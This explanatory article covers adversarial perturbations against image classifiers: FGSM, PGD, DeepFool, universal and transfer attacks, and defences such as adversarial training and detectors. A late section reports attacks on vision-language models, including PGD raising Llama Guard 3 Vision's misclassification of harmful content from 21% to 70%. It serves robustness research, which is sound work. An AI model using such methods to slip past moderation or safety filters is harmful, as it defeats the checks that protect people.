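# Adversarial perturbations in image classification: how they work and how they are used to harden and probe detectors

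## Image classifiers, perturbations and the three kinds of detector

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "robin" or "stop sign". Most classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the picture's pixels, computed to make the classifier return a wrong label while the picture looks the same to a person. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, gives a typical example. The neural network VGG-19 labelled a photograph "robin" with 98.23% confidence. Changing each pixel by at most 4 brightness steps out of 255, too little for a viewer to notice, made the network mislabel the bird.

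Attackers can use adversarial perturbations to make a face-recognition gate admit the wrong person or a moderation filter let a banned image through, two examples from *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Defenders compute the same perturbations to train more robust classifiers and to find out how easily an existing one breaks.

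### From pixels to probabilities

A classifier receives a colour picture as a list of numbers. Each pixel has three brightness values, for red, green and blue, and an ordinary image file stores each value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255. Software usually divides the values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. A picture of 256 × 256 pixels is then a list, or vector, of 196,608 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space of 196,608 dimensions. Altering the picture slightly moves that point a short distance.

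The network puts the vector $x$ through many layers of arithmetic. The constants in that arithmetic are the network's weights, which training has set. At the end stands one raw score for each class, the logit, written $f_k(x)$ for class $k$. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

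For example, a classifier with three classes might output logits of 4.0 for robin, 2.0 for cat and 1.0 for dog when given a photograph of a robin. The exponentials of these logits are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7. Dividing each by that total gives 84.4% for robin, 11.4% for cat and 4.2% for dog, so the classifier returns "robin". Adding 10 to all three logits would not change these percentages, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

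### Margin, decision boundary and gradient

The most useful of those differences is the margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. In the example it is 4.0 − 2.0 = 2.0. If a perturbation shifts the logits to 2.9, 3.1 and 1.0, the margin becomes −0.2, the probabilities become 42.2%, 51.5% and 6.3%, and the classifier returns "cat". A margin below zero always means a wrong label. The correct class is unknown at run time, so Zhang and colleagues, who build a detector on the margin, compute it for the predicted class instead. That version is never negative.

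The decision boundary is the set of images at which two classes tie for the highest score. A perturbation produces a wrong label by pushing an image across this boundary. Ordinary testing reveals little about how near the boundary lies. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, notes that standard training optimizes a model to be correct at the observed examples. It sets no requirement for the points around them, so a classifier can score very well on its test set and still have a boundary very close to most of the test images.

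An attacker can use the gradient to find a direction toward the boundary. The gradient lists, for each of the image's 196,608 values, the rate at which the margin would change if that value rose slightly. Where the entry is −3, raising the value by 0.01 lowers the margin by about 0.03. Attack methods often use the gradient of the loss instead. The loss is the measure of error that training tries to reduce by adjusting the weights, and is commonly the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. In the example, it rises from 0.17 to 0.86 as the classifier's answer changes from robin to cat. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss.

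### The adversarial problem

A perturbation, $\delta$, is a list of changes, one per pixel value. Its L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. Its L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance. A perturbation counts as small if its norm is no larger than a set budget, $\varepsilon$.

The two norms allow different changes to an image. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses the standard settings for CIFAR-10, an L∞ budget of 8/255 or an L2 budget of 0.5. CIFAR-10 is a collection of 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes, and each image has 3,072 values. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. Spread evenly, an L2 budget of 0.5 allows a change of only about 2.3/255 per value. But an attacker could also use the whole L2 budget to change one value by half the full brightness range,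 which the L∞ budget forbids.

The very smallest budgets can be justified on principle. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, observed that an 8-bit file discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not respond to changes smaller than that. Larger budgets are conventions about what an attacker may do, and a norm only roughly approximates what people can see.

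With these pieces the problem is short. Given an image $x$ with correct label $y$, find a perturbation $\delta$ such that

$$\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \arg\max_k f_k(x+\delta) \ne y,$$

with every value of $x+\delta$ still between 0 and 1. Some statements, including the one in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026), require instead that the label differ from the one the classifier gave the original. The two conditions agree whenever the classifier was right to begin with. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one and is usually harder. In practice the search consists of raising the loss as far as the budget allows. Finding a suitable $\delta$ settles the matter for that image. Failing to find one proves very little, since a better search might have succeeded.

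How well an attacker can search for a perturbation depends on their access to the model. A white-box attacker can compute gradients directly from the model's weights, which a black-box attacker doesn't have. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, divides black-box attacks into score-based attacks, which use the model's confidence scores or logits, and decision-based attacks, which use only its final label. Recent attacks of these kinds typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. In a transfer attack, which is also black-box, the attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute model and hopes that it also works on the target. Few real attackers have white-box access, but evaluators assume it because it approximates the worst case. For an adaptive attack, evaluators also assume that the attacker has full knowledge of any defence around the model.

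A classifier's clean accuracy is the percentage of test images it labels correctly without any perturbation. Its robust accuracy is the percentage it still labels correctly under the strongest perturbation found within the budget. Bunzel collected both for 186 models trained to resist perturbations, with robust accuracy taken from AutoAttack, a standard bundle of four attacks. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the 98 models averaged 87.5% clean and 53.4% robust. At the milder L2 budget of 0.5, the averages were 91.8% and 76.4%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of everyday photographs, 30 models averaged 73.1% clean and 46.7% robust at 4/255. Because robust accuracy depends on the strongest perturbation found so far, it can only fall as attacks improve. NIST describes a long record of published defences that looked strong until somebody attacked them properly.

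### The 2013 discovery

Christian Szegedy and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention in 2013 with *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image, measured by the L2 norm, that would make an accurate object-recognition network produce a wrong label of their choosing. They found such changes reliably, and on ImageNet people could not tell the altered images from the originals. They named the altered images "adversarial examples".

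This surprised people because the networks generalised so well. A network that correctly labels thousands of photographs it has never seen appears to have learned what the objects look like, so a faint change to the pixels should not change its answer. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that such classifiers had not learned the underlying concepts, and compared them to a Potemkin village, which is convincing only from the expected viewpoint. The same altered picture also often fooled networks with a different design, or networks trained on a different part of the data, so the fault could not be an accident of one set of weights.

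NIST traces attacks on the simple linear classifiers in spam filters back to 2004. It also credits Battista Biggio and colleagues with independently discovering the gradient-based method in the same year as Szegedy's group. Szegedy's group found that a shallow softmax classifier was also vulnerable, so depth alone could not explain the vulnerability.

### Three kinds of detector

The word "detector" has three easily confused meanings in this literature. Work on the adversarial robustness of detectors usually concerns attacks on systems that identify AI-generated images, whereas adversarial detection means identifying adversarial attacks.

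An AI-image detector judges whether a picture is a photograph or machine-made, deepfakes included. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function that returns the probability that an image is AI-generated, with a threshold above which the system calls the image fake. That makes it a classifier with two classes, so everything said above about margins, boundaries and budgets applies to it. It can also fail without an adversary. The detector in *MiraGe* (Shi, Lu and colleagues, 2025), trained on the output of one image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, reached 92.6% average accuracy on a benchmark of eight generators. On Chameleon, a collection of generated pictures that artists and photographers had retouched by hand, its accuracy was 69.1%, and it caught only 29.7% of the fakes. Any test with perturbations therefore also needs to report the detector's accuracy on unperturbed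 images.

An adversarial-input detector works alongside an unchanged classifier and flags images that carry an adversarial perturbation. Zhang and colleagues describe a system that refuses flagged images and passes them to a fallback, such as a human reviewer. They sort existing detectors into three kinds: extra networks that look for anomalies, statistics computed from the classifier's predictions or gradients, and attack methods used as measuring tools. An attacker who knows about the detector can try to fool it and the classifier together, which is why *GraphRectify* (2026), a recent design, includes such attacks in its evaluation. Detectors have a poor record against these attacks. NIST cites work that bypassed ten detection methods, and a later result that detecting adversarial examples is as difficult as building a defence against them.

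An out-of-distribution detector flags inputs unlike the model's training data. It is needed because softmax divides 100% of the probability among the known classes whatever the picture shows, so the robin–cat–dog classifier has to give a teapot one of its three labels. The detector computes a separate score for each input. *The Best of Both Worlds* (2024) gives the usual rule, which counts an input as "in" if its score is at or below a threshold and "out" if it is above. *COOkeD* (2025) restricts "out" to new classes, so a dog photographed in odd light still counts as "in" because the classifier should still label it correctly.

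Many of these detectors compute their score from the classifier's uncertainty. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) objects to this on principle, because uncertainty about which label fits is different from evidence that the input comes from outside the training distribution. A classifier trained on cats and dogs can be very uncertain about which one a blurred photo shows, even though the photo is in-distribution. It may well also label a teapot "robin" with high confidence, despite never having been trained on teapots.

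For the three-class classifier, ideal detectors of each kind would behave like this:

| Image | AI-image detector | Adversarial-input detector | Out-of-distribution detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a robin | passes | passes | passes |
| The same photograph, adversarially perturbed | passes | flags | passes |
| Photograph of a teapot | passes | passes | flags |
| AI-generated robin | flags | passes | passes |
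| AI-generated robin, perturbed to pass as a photograph | flags | flags | passes |

In practice, a generated image of a robin may differ from the training photographs in fine detail, and an out-of-distribution detector that responds to such detail could flag it even though robin is a known class.

### Hardening and probing

Defenders compute perturbations for two purposes. The first is hardening, usually called adversarial training, which means training a classifier or detector on perturbed images with their correct labels so that it learns to resist perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues made this practical with a fast way to compute perturbations, and their network's error rate on perturbed images of handwritten digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

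The other purpose is probing, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and measures how it responds. The model being tested is sometimes a detector. Eddoubi and colleagues released 216,000 perturbed images, including both photographs and AI-generated pictures, that anyone can use to test an AI-image detector. A detector that fails on them is not robust, but one that passes may still fail on a perturbation computed specifically against it.

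Some detectors test a single image. The defender adds their own perturbation to an incoming image and records how the classifier's scores change. Zhang and colleagues explain that this can work because an attacker with a limited budget cannot move an image far past the decision boundary, so a successfully perturbed image tends to have a small margin for its new, wrong label. Pushing it across the boundary again therefore takes less effort than pushing an unperturbed image across, and the defender can measure that effort without knowing the image's true label.

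## How a small perturbation moves an image across a decision boundary

A budget of 8/255 lets each pixel value change by only about 3% of the brightness range. This can be enough to overturn a confident answer because an image has so many values, and a computed perturbation moves every one of them in the direction that lowers the correct class's score. Goodfellow and colleagues first made this argument for linear classifiers, whose logits are weighted sums of the pixel values. They then proposed that neural networks behave enough like linear classifiers to share the weakness.

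### How many small changes add up

Let $M(x)$ be the margin of image $x$ and $w$ its gradient, with one entry $w_i$ for each pixel value. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

$$M(x+\delta) \approx M(x) + \sum_i w_i \delta_i .$$

For a linear classifier the two sides are exactly equal. The attacker wants the sum to be as negative as possible while every $\delta_i$ stays between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. Each term can be settled on its own. Where $w_i$ is positive, the best choice is to lower the value by the full $\varepsilon$, and where $w_i$ is negative, to raise it by the full $\varepsilon$. Either way the term contributes $-\varepsilon|w_i|$, so the best perturbation and its effect are

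$$\delta_i = -\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i), \qquad M(x+\delta) \approx M(x) - \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| .$$

If the image has $n$ values and the entries of $w$ have average absolute value $m$, the margin falls by $\varepsilon m n$. The L∞ norm of the perturbation is $\varepsilon$ however large the image is, but its effect on the margin grows with $n$.

For example, a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose that a classifier with two classes, robin and cat, gives a photograph of a robin a margin of 4, which softmax turns into 98% confidence. Suppose also that every entry of the gradient is 0.001 in size, some positive and some negative. Changing one value by 8/255 then moves the margin by about 0.00003. Changing all of them, each in its harmful direction, moves it by

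$$\frac{8}{255} \times 150{,}528 \times 0.001 \approx 4.7 .$$

The margin drops from 4 to about −0.7, confidence in "robin" falls from 98% to about 33%, and the classifier returns "cat". The margin reaches zero at about 6.8/255, so the attacker did not need the whole budget.

Random changes of the same size barely move the margin. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by 8/255, about half of the changes lower the margin and half raise it, so they nearly cancel. The net change is typically about $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$, here 0.012. The computed perturbation therefore moves the margin about 390 times as far as a random one, a factor equal to the square root of the number of values. A random perturbation would typically have to change each value by ten times the full brightness range to move the margin by 4.

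Real networks show the same contrast. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues added random noise to images from MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 pixel handwritten digits. The noise had a standard deviation equal to the full brightness range and made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Perturbations computed for the classifier, with an average size of about 6% of the brightness range, reduced its accuracy to zero.

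The best-known example is a photograph of a panda, which GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues changed each pixel value by 0.007, which on GoogLeNet's internal scale is about the smallest step an 8-bit file can record. GoogLeNet then labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The perturbation alone looks like coloured static, and GoogLeNet labelled it "nematode" with only 8.2% confidence, so the perturbation did not work by resembling a gibbon.

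The argument assumes that the gradient's entries stay about the same size as images get larger. If they shrank as $1/n$, the total effect would not grow. Why trained networks have such large gradients is a separate question.

### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues turned the linear argument into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It uses the gradient of the loss $L$ in place of the gradient of the margin:

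$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big) .$$

The attacker runs the image through the network and computes the loss for the correct label $y$. One backward pass, the same calculation that training uses for the weights, gives the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value. The attacker keeps only the signs of the gradient, multiplies them by $\varepsilon$, adds the result to the image and clips any value outside the range from 0 to 1.

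With two classes, this is the perturbation derived above. The loss is then $\log(1+e^{-M})$, and its gradient is $-(1-p)\,w$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. The factor $1-p$ is positive, so it changes the size of the gradient but not the signs. With more classes, the gradient of the loss pushes toward all the wrong classes, weighted by their probabilities.

The sizes of the weights can be discarded because an L∞ budget limits the change to each value separately. Changing one value less doesn't allow a larger change to another, so even values that hardly matter should change by the full amount. An L2 budget limits the combined size of the changes, so the best perturbation is proportional to $w$.

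On a linear model, FGSM finds the worst perturbation within the allowed size. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. FGSM with $\varepsilon$ = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The change is large and visible, but the digits are almost purely black and white, and people still read them easily. The method also worked on deeper networks, where it is only an approximation. At $\varepsilon$ = 0.1, measured on rescaled pixel values, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 mislabelled 87.15% of the images and gave its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of a method that needs so little computation as evidence that the networks are close to linear.

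### Projected gradient descent

FGSM decides the direction of every change at the original image, before anything has moved. If the gradient turns along the way, some of those changes stop helping. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\big)\Big) .$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any value outside the budget back to the nearest allowed value. The search usually starts from a random point within the budget. The method is called "descent", a term from optimization, because increasing the loss is the same as decreasing its negative.

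For example, suppose a pixel value starts at brightness 100 out of 255, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2, so the value can range from 92 to 108. A random start might put it at 103, and two steps upward take it to 105 and then 107. A third would take it to 109, so the projection sets it to 108. By then all the other values have changed too, and the gradient for this one may have reversed. If so, the next step takes it back to 106. FGSM would have moved it to 108 in a single step and stopped.

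*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard test of robustness. A CIFAR-10 network trained to resist perturbations labelled 87.3% of the test images correctly without a perturbation and 56.1% after FGSM at 8/255. Its accuracy fell to 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the network's robustness by about ten percentage points.

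Fooling an ordinary network seldom takes so much effort. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded every step of PGD against small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 greyscale pictures of clothing. The network with ordinary training scored 91.6% on clean images, but under 20 steps of PGD with three random starts, it mislabelled all 10,000 test images. Durgule also followed single attacks on 3,000 images that the network had labelled correctly, and the failures were concentrated at the first step. The budget was generous, at 0.1 (about 26/255), but each step used only a quarter of it. The later steps matter mostly against networks trained to resist attacks.

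PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, because the loss of a neural network has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues checked this by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks it reached were far apart, in nearly perpendicular directions, but almost equally high. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but conceded that isolated higher peaks could exist. Evaluators have since moved to stronger combinations of attacks, such as AutoAttack.

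### DeepFool and the distance to the boundary

FGSM and PGD both start from a fixed budget and look for a wrong label within it. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, asked how small a perturbation could be and still change the label. For a linear classifier with two classes there is an exact answer. The boundary is a flat surface, the shortest way to it runs straight along the gradient, and its length is

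$$d = \frac{M(x)}{\|w\|_2} .$$

In the robin example, the L2 norm of the gradient is 0.001 × √150,528 ≈ 0.39, so the distance to the boundary is 4 / 0.39 ≈ 10.3. Spread evenly over all the values, this distance changes each one by about 6.8/255, the same figure as before. The two calculations agree because every entry of the gradient has the same size. In general, the size of the smallest L∞ perturbation is the margin divided by the sum of the $|w_i|$, and this perturbation points in a different direction from the smallest L2 one.

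With more than two classes, the nearest boundary may not be the one with the second-highest-scoring class. In the earlier example, the logits were 4 for robin, 2 for cat and 1 for dog. "Cat" is 2 behind, and if the gradient of that gap has a norm of 0.2, its boundary is 10 away. "Dog" is 3 behind, but if the gradient of its gap has a norm of 0.5, its boundary is only 6 away. DeepFool therefore divides the gap by the gradient norm for every other class and moves the image toward the boundary with the smallest result. A defender likewise needs both the margin and the gradient to estimate how far an image is from the boundary.

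A real boundary is curved, so one such step usually lands near it rather than on it. DeepFool then recomputes the logits and gradients at the new point and takes another step, much as Newton's method finds the root of an equation. In the original experiments, it usually needed fewer than three iterations. It then lengthens the total perturbation by 2% to make sure the image crosses the boundary. The method is greedy and may miss a shorter route, so the length of the perturbation it finds is an upper limit on the true distance to the boundary.

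That limit was very low on ImageNet, where DeepFool's average perturbation had an L2 norm of 0.27% of the image's own norm for the network CaffeNet and 0.19% for GoogLeNet. FGSM needed 3.5% and 4.7% on the same networks to change the labels of 90% of the images. This comparison favors DeepFool, because FGSM was built for the L∞ norm and used one budget for every image, while DeepFool fitted the length to each image separately. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured both methods by the L∞ norm on smaller images, DeepFool's perturbations were still smaller, but only by a factor of about two to three.

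### Where the linear approximation fails

Many networks are exactly linear over short distances because they are built from rectified linear units, which output zero when their input is negative and pass a positive input on unchanged. As long as no unit switches between these two states, every logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values. When a unit switches, the image enters a new linear region with a somewhat different gradient. The linear argument is reliable if neighbouring regions have roughly the same gradient.

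Goodfellow and colleagues moved one handwritten 4 along its FGSM direction and plotted all ten logits. The lines were conspicuously straight over long stretches, and the wrong labels persisted across a wide range of $\varepsilon$. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) used a more exact test, computing the linear regions along a line through the image. The original image and its FGSM version lay in different regions, and the line between them crossed significantly more regions than a line in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation.

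That conclusion is right about the strict version, in which one linear formula covers both images, but it weakens the looser version less. Two regions can have nearly the same gradient, so the error of the linear prediction cannot be judged from the number of crossings. An attack also needs only most of the gradient's signs to stay correct, since a few thousand wrong signs among 150,528 would barely reduce its effect.

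The size of the budget matters more. Mądry and colleagues found that with small budgets, the loss was often linear enough for FGSM to give a result close to PGD's. As the budget grew, the best perturbations aligned less with the gradient at the original image. Some pointed partly against it, so the linear formula would have predicted a lower loss. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that on some datasets FGSM never got every image misclassified, however large $\varepsilon$ was.

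A network can also become less linear during training. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM-perturbed images and tracked how closely the gradients at neighbouring points agreed in direction. Around the 23rd pass through the training data, that agreement collapsed, accuracy under PGD dropped suddenly, and a gap opened between the losses that FGSM and PGD could reach. The same thing happened in a network with a single convolutional layer, where the agreement fell to 0.08 out of a maximum of 1. Setting one group of weights to zero brought it back to 0.71. The loss surface had become so curved that FGSM's single long step failed to find an effective perturbation, while PGD's several short steps still succeeded.

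But agreement between gradients does not measure robustness. Durgule compared the gradients at successive PGD steps in two networks trained to resist budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. At the first step, the average agreement was 0.76 in one and 0.20 in the other. Yet the two were about equally robust at a budget of 0.1, still labelling 73.0% and 75.3% of test images correctly.

### Universal perturbations

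So far, each perturbation was computed for one image. In a linear classifier the gradient is the same everywhere, so a perturbation that pushes one robin toward "cat" pushes every robin toward "cat" by the same amount. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found something similar in deep networks, where a single perturbation changes the label of most images.

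The algorithm for finding a shared perturbation starts at zero and goes through a set of images one at a time. If the current perturbation already changes an image's label, the algorithm moves to the next image. Otherwise, it uses DeepFool to find the smallest additional change that takes the image to the decision boundary, adds that change to the shared perturbation, and trims the total to stay within a size limit. It makes several passes through the images until the perturbation changes enough of the labels.

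"Universal Adversarial Perturbations" used 10,000 ImageNet training images to compute a single perturbation for each of six networks, with a budget of 10/255. On 50,000 unseen images, these perturbations changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the labels, depending on the network. For GoogLeNet, even 500 training images, fewer than one for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, gave a perturbation that changed more than 30% of the labels. These figures count every changed label, including labels that were already wrong.

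On CaffeNet, the universal perturbation changed 85% of the labels at an L2 norm of 2,000 (on the 0–255 scale), while a random perturbation of the same norm changed 10%. A random perturbation would need a norm of about 20,000 to have a similar effect. If the boundaries near different images faced in unrelated directions, no single perturbation could do much better than a random one, so the boundaries must share some directions.

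To test this, "Universal adversarial perturbations" computed the shortest perturbation to the boundary for each of many images and looked for patterns in the directions. A small number of directions accounted for most of the variation. A random combination of the 100 most important directions changed nearly 38% of the labels on new images, compared with 10% for a perturbation drawn from all possible directions. The paper's algorithm changes even more labels because it searches for the best combination instead of drawing one at random. Running it on the same images in a different order produced perturbations that looked alike but were nearly perpendicular to one another.

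Most of the perturbed images ended up with one of a few dominant labels, even though the algorithm did not target those labels. We would expect this if the classifier is partly linear. A perturbation that pushes robins toward "cat" also pushes cats further into "cat", so with two classes it can change the labels of only one class. With 1,000 classes, nearly every image starts outside the few dominant classes and can be pushed into them.

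### Transfer between models

The linear picture can also explain why perturbations transfer between models. A perturbation $\delta$ computed on one model shifts a second model's margin by the sum of $w_i\delta_i$, where $w$ is the second model's gradient. To lower that margin, the signs of the two gradients only need to agree more often than chance, if the entries are similar in size. Suppose a second classifier in the robin example has the same margin of 4 and gradient entries of the same size, but its signs match the first classifier's for only 60% of the values. The 40% that disagree cancel two-thirds of the effect of those that agree, and the margin still drops by about 0.94. That is nearly 80 times the typical effect of random signs, but well short of the 4 needed to change the label. Agreement would have to exceed 92% for the same perturbation to change both classifiers' labels.

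This would explain why transfer is usually partial and improves with larger perturbations, as Szegedy and colleagues found. They split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained two networks of different sizes on the first half and a third network on the second. The perturbations that made the first network misclassify every image had an average size of 0.062. They made the second network misclassify 26.2% of the images and the third 5.9%. Random noise of about that size gave error rates of 2.2% to 2.6%, hardly above the networks' normal rates. When the researchers enlarged the perturbations to 0.1, the error rates rose to 98% for the second network and 43% for the third, while random noise of that size still gave error rates below 3%.

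Szegedy's group suggested that adversarial examples might be scattered through the space of images like the rational numbers among the reals, rare but close to every point. Goodfellow and colleagues objected that separate models would then have no reason to fail on the same images. They proposed that networks trained on the same task all come to resemble the same linear classifier, and tested this with perturbations computed on a deep network. When a linear classifier also mislabelled a perturbed image, it assigned the same wrong label as the deep network 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function network, which is much less linear, the figure was 54.3% of the perturbed images that it also mislabelled. They concluded that linear behaviour explains much, but not all, of why adversarial examples transfer between models.

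Universal perturbations also transfer between networks. The one that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed on VGG-19 changed 77.8% of that network's labels and between 53.6% and 73.5% of the labels on the five other networks. The one computed on GoogLeNet transferred less well, changing 39.2% to 46.2% of the other networks' labels. An attacker who knows only the target's task could therefore expect to change a good share of its labels with a perturbation computed in advance on another network.

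How well a perturbation transfers depends heavily on the substitute model used to compute it. Seven steps of PGD run directly on the robust CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reduced its accuracy from 87.3% to 50.0%. Perturbations computed on a separately trained copy with the same robust training reduced it to 64.2%, and those computed on a copy with ordinary training reduced it only to 86.0%.

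### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and writes an answer. It has no fixed list of image labels, but it still computes a loss for any given answer, and that loss has a gradient with respect to the pixels, so PGD works almost unchanged. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, used it on two models with public weights, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision. They asked each model 500 questions about photographs, leaving the questions' wording unchanged. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

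| L∞ budget | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 36.2% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 33.0% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 37.4% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 31.4% |

Llama and LLaVA both lost accuracy under perturbations that people would hardly notice, but neither collapsed as ordinary classifiers do. At a budget of 8/255, Llama lost 9.8 points from a baseline of 42.8%, almost a quarter of its correct answers, while LLaVA lost about a tenth. This makes it doubtful that Llama is the more robust of the two, as Fox and colleagues concluded because its losses stopped growing at large budgets. Llama's baseline was also far below the 75.2% that Meta reports, a gap that Fox and colleagues attribute mainly to how they set the model up.

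The attack was probably too weak to show how vulnerable the models are. Every perturbation allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 128/255, so the best attack cannot do worse with the larger budget, yet Llama's accuracy went up. Sampling error of 3 to 4 points could account for some of the increase. At 128/255 an attacker can turn any photograph into a plain grey rectangle, yet LLaVA still scored 67.4%. Lucky guesses may have helped, as may lenient scoring, which counted an answer as correct if it contained a reference answer or was part of one. But the search was also short, with 5 steps at the smallest budget and 30 at the largest.

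More determined attackers have done much more damage. Fox and colleagues report that Luke Bailey and colleagues used a method based on PGD to make a LLaVA model produce outputs they chose, including exact strings of text. Each of their four kinds of attack succeeded more than 80% of the time, with perturbation budgets between 1/255 and 64/255. Christian Schlarmann and Matthias Hein needed a budget of only 1/255 to control the captions written by OpenFlamingo, another open model.

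Perturbations can also transfer to commercial models. In 2023 Yinpeng Dong and colleagues computed perturbations without access to the weights of Google's Bard, and 22% of them led it to describe the image wrongly. The same images had a success rate of 26% on Bing Chat, 45% on GPT-4V and 86% on ERNIE Bot. All of these models are now old. Safety filters can be vulnerable to perturbations too. In Meta's tests of Llama Guard 3 Vision, a model that screens images and text for harmful content, PGD at 8/255 raised the share of harmful content that it misclassified from 21% to 70%.

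## Which spatial frequencies adversarial perturbations use

Adversarial perturbations computed for ordinary classifiers usually spread over nearly all spatial frequencies, and where they concentrate depends on the training images, the network and the attack. People often describe them more narrowly as high-frequency noise, meaning changes that alternate between lighter and darker from one pixel to the next, and the panda's perturbation did look like coloured static. A defender could remove a perturbation made only of high frequencies by blurring each incoming image slightly, but attackers can deliberately keep to low frequencies, which blurring hardly affects.

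### Measuring a perturbation's frequencies

Spatial frequency counts how many times a wave of brightness goes from light to dark and back across the image. In an image 224 pixels wide, it runs from 0, a uniform change in brightness, up to 112 cycles, where neighbouring pixels alternate. The two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites any picture as a sum of such waves, with different frequencies and directions. For a perturbation $\delta$ of $M \times N$ pixels, the coefficient of the wave with $u$ cycles in one direction and $v$ in the other is

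$$\hat\delta(u,v) = \sum_{m=0}^{M-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} \delta(m,n)\, e^{-2\pi i\left(\frac{um}{M}+\frac{vn}{N}\right)} .$$

The exponential is shorthand for a cosine wave and a sine wave. The formula multiplies the change at each pixel by the wave's value there and sums the products. If the changes rise and fall in step with the wave, the products add up to a large coefficient, and otherwise they mostly cancel.

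The squared coefficients add up to the perturbation's squared L2 norm, apart from a constant:

$$\sum_{m,n} \delta(m,n)^2 = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{u,v} |\hat\delta(u,v)|^2 .$$

This total is the perturbation's energy, and the equation shows how it divides exactly among the frequencies. To find the share in a band, researchers subtract the clean image from the perturbed one, transform each colour channel, add up the squared coefficients in the band and divide by the total. Some instead use the discrete cosine transform (DCT), a similar transform that uses only cosines.

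Suppose an attacker changes each of the four pixels in a row by 8 brightness levels. If the changes are (+8, +8, +8, +8), all their energy is at frequency 0. If they are (+8, +8, −8, −8), it is all at one cycle per row, and if they are (+8, −8, +8, −8), it is all at two cycles per row, the highest frequency that fits. The L∞ and L2 norms are the same for all three, so the usual limits on perturbation size do not favour any frequency.

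An image has far more high-frequency waves than low-frequency ones, because more combinations of $u$ and $v$ give a high overall frequency, and this causes much of the confusion in this literature. In a 224 × 224 image, about 80% of the coefficients lie above 56 cycles and only 5% below 28. Pure random noise has the same average energy in every coefficient, so about 80% of its energy also lies above 56 cycles. A researcher who averages the energy within each band would call this noise evenly spread, while one who adds up the energy in each band would call it mostly high-frequency.

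### Ordinary and adversarially trained networks

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) made the standard measurement in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. They ran PGD on CIFAR-10 test images, kept the perturbations that produced a wrong label and averaged the size of each Fourier coefficient. The perturbations for a normally trained network were spread evenly over the frequencies. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, which carry broad shapes and shading, so an evenly spread perturbation looks high-frequency by comparison. Adversarial training shifted the perturbations towards low frequencies, and their spectrum resembled that of the photographs.

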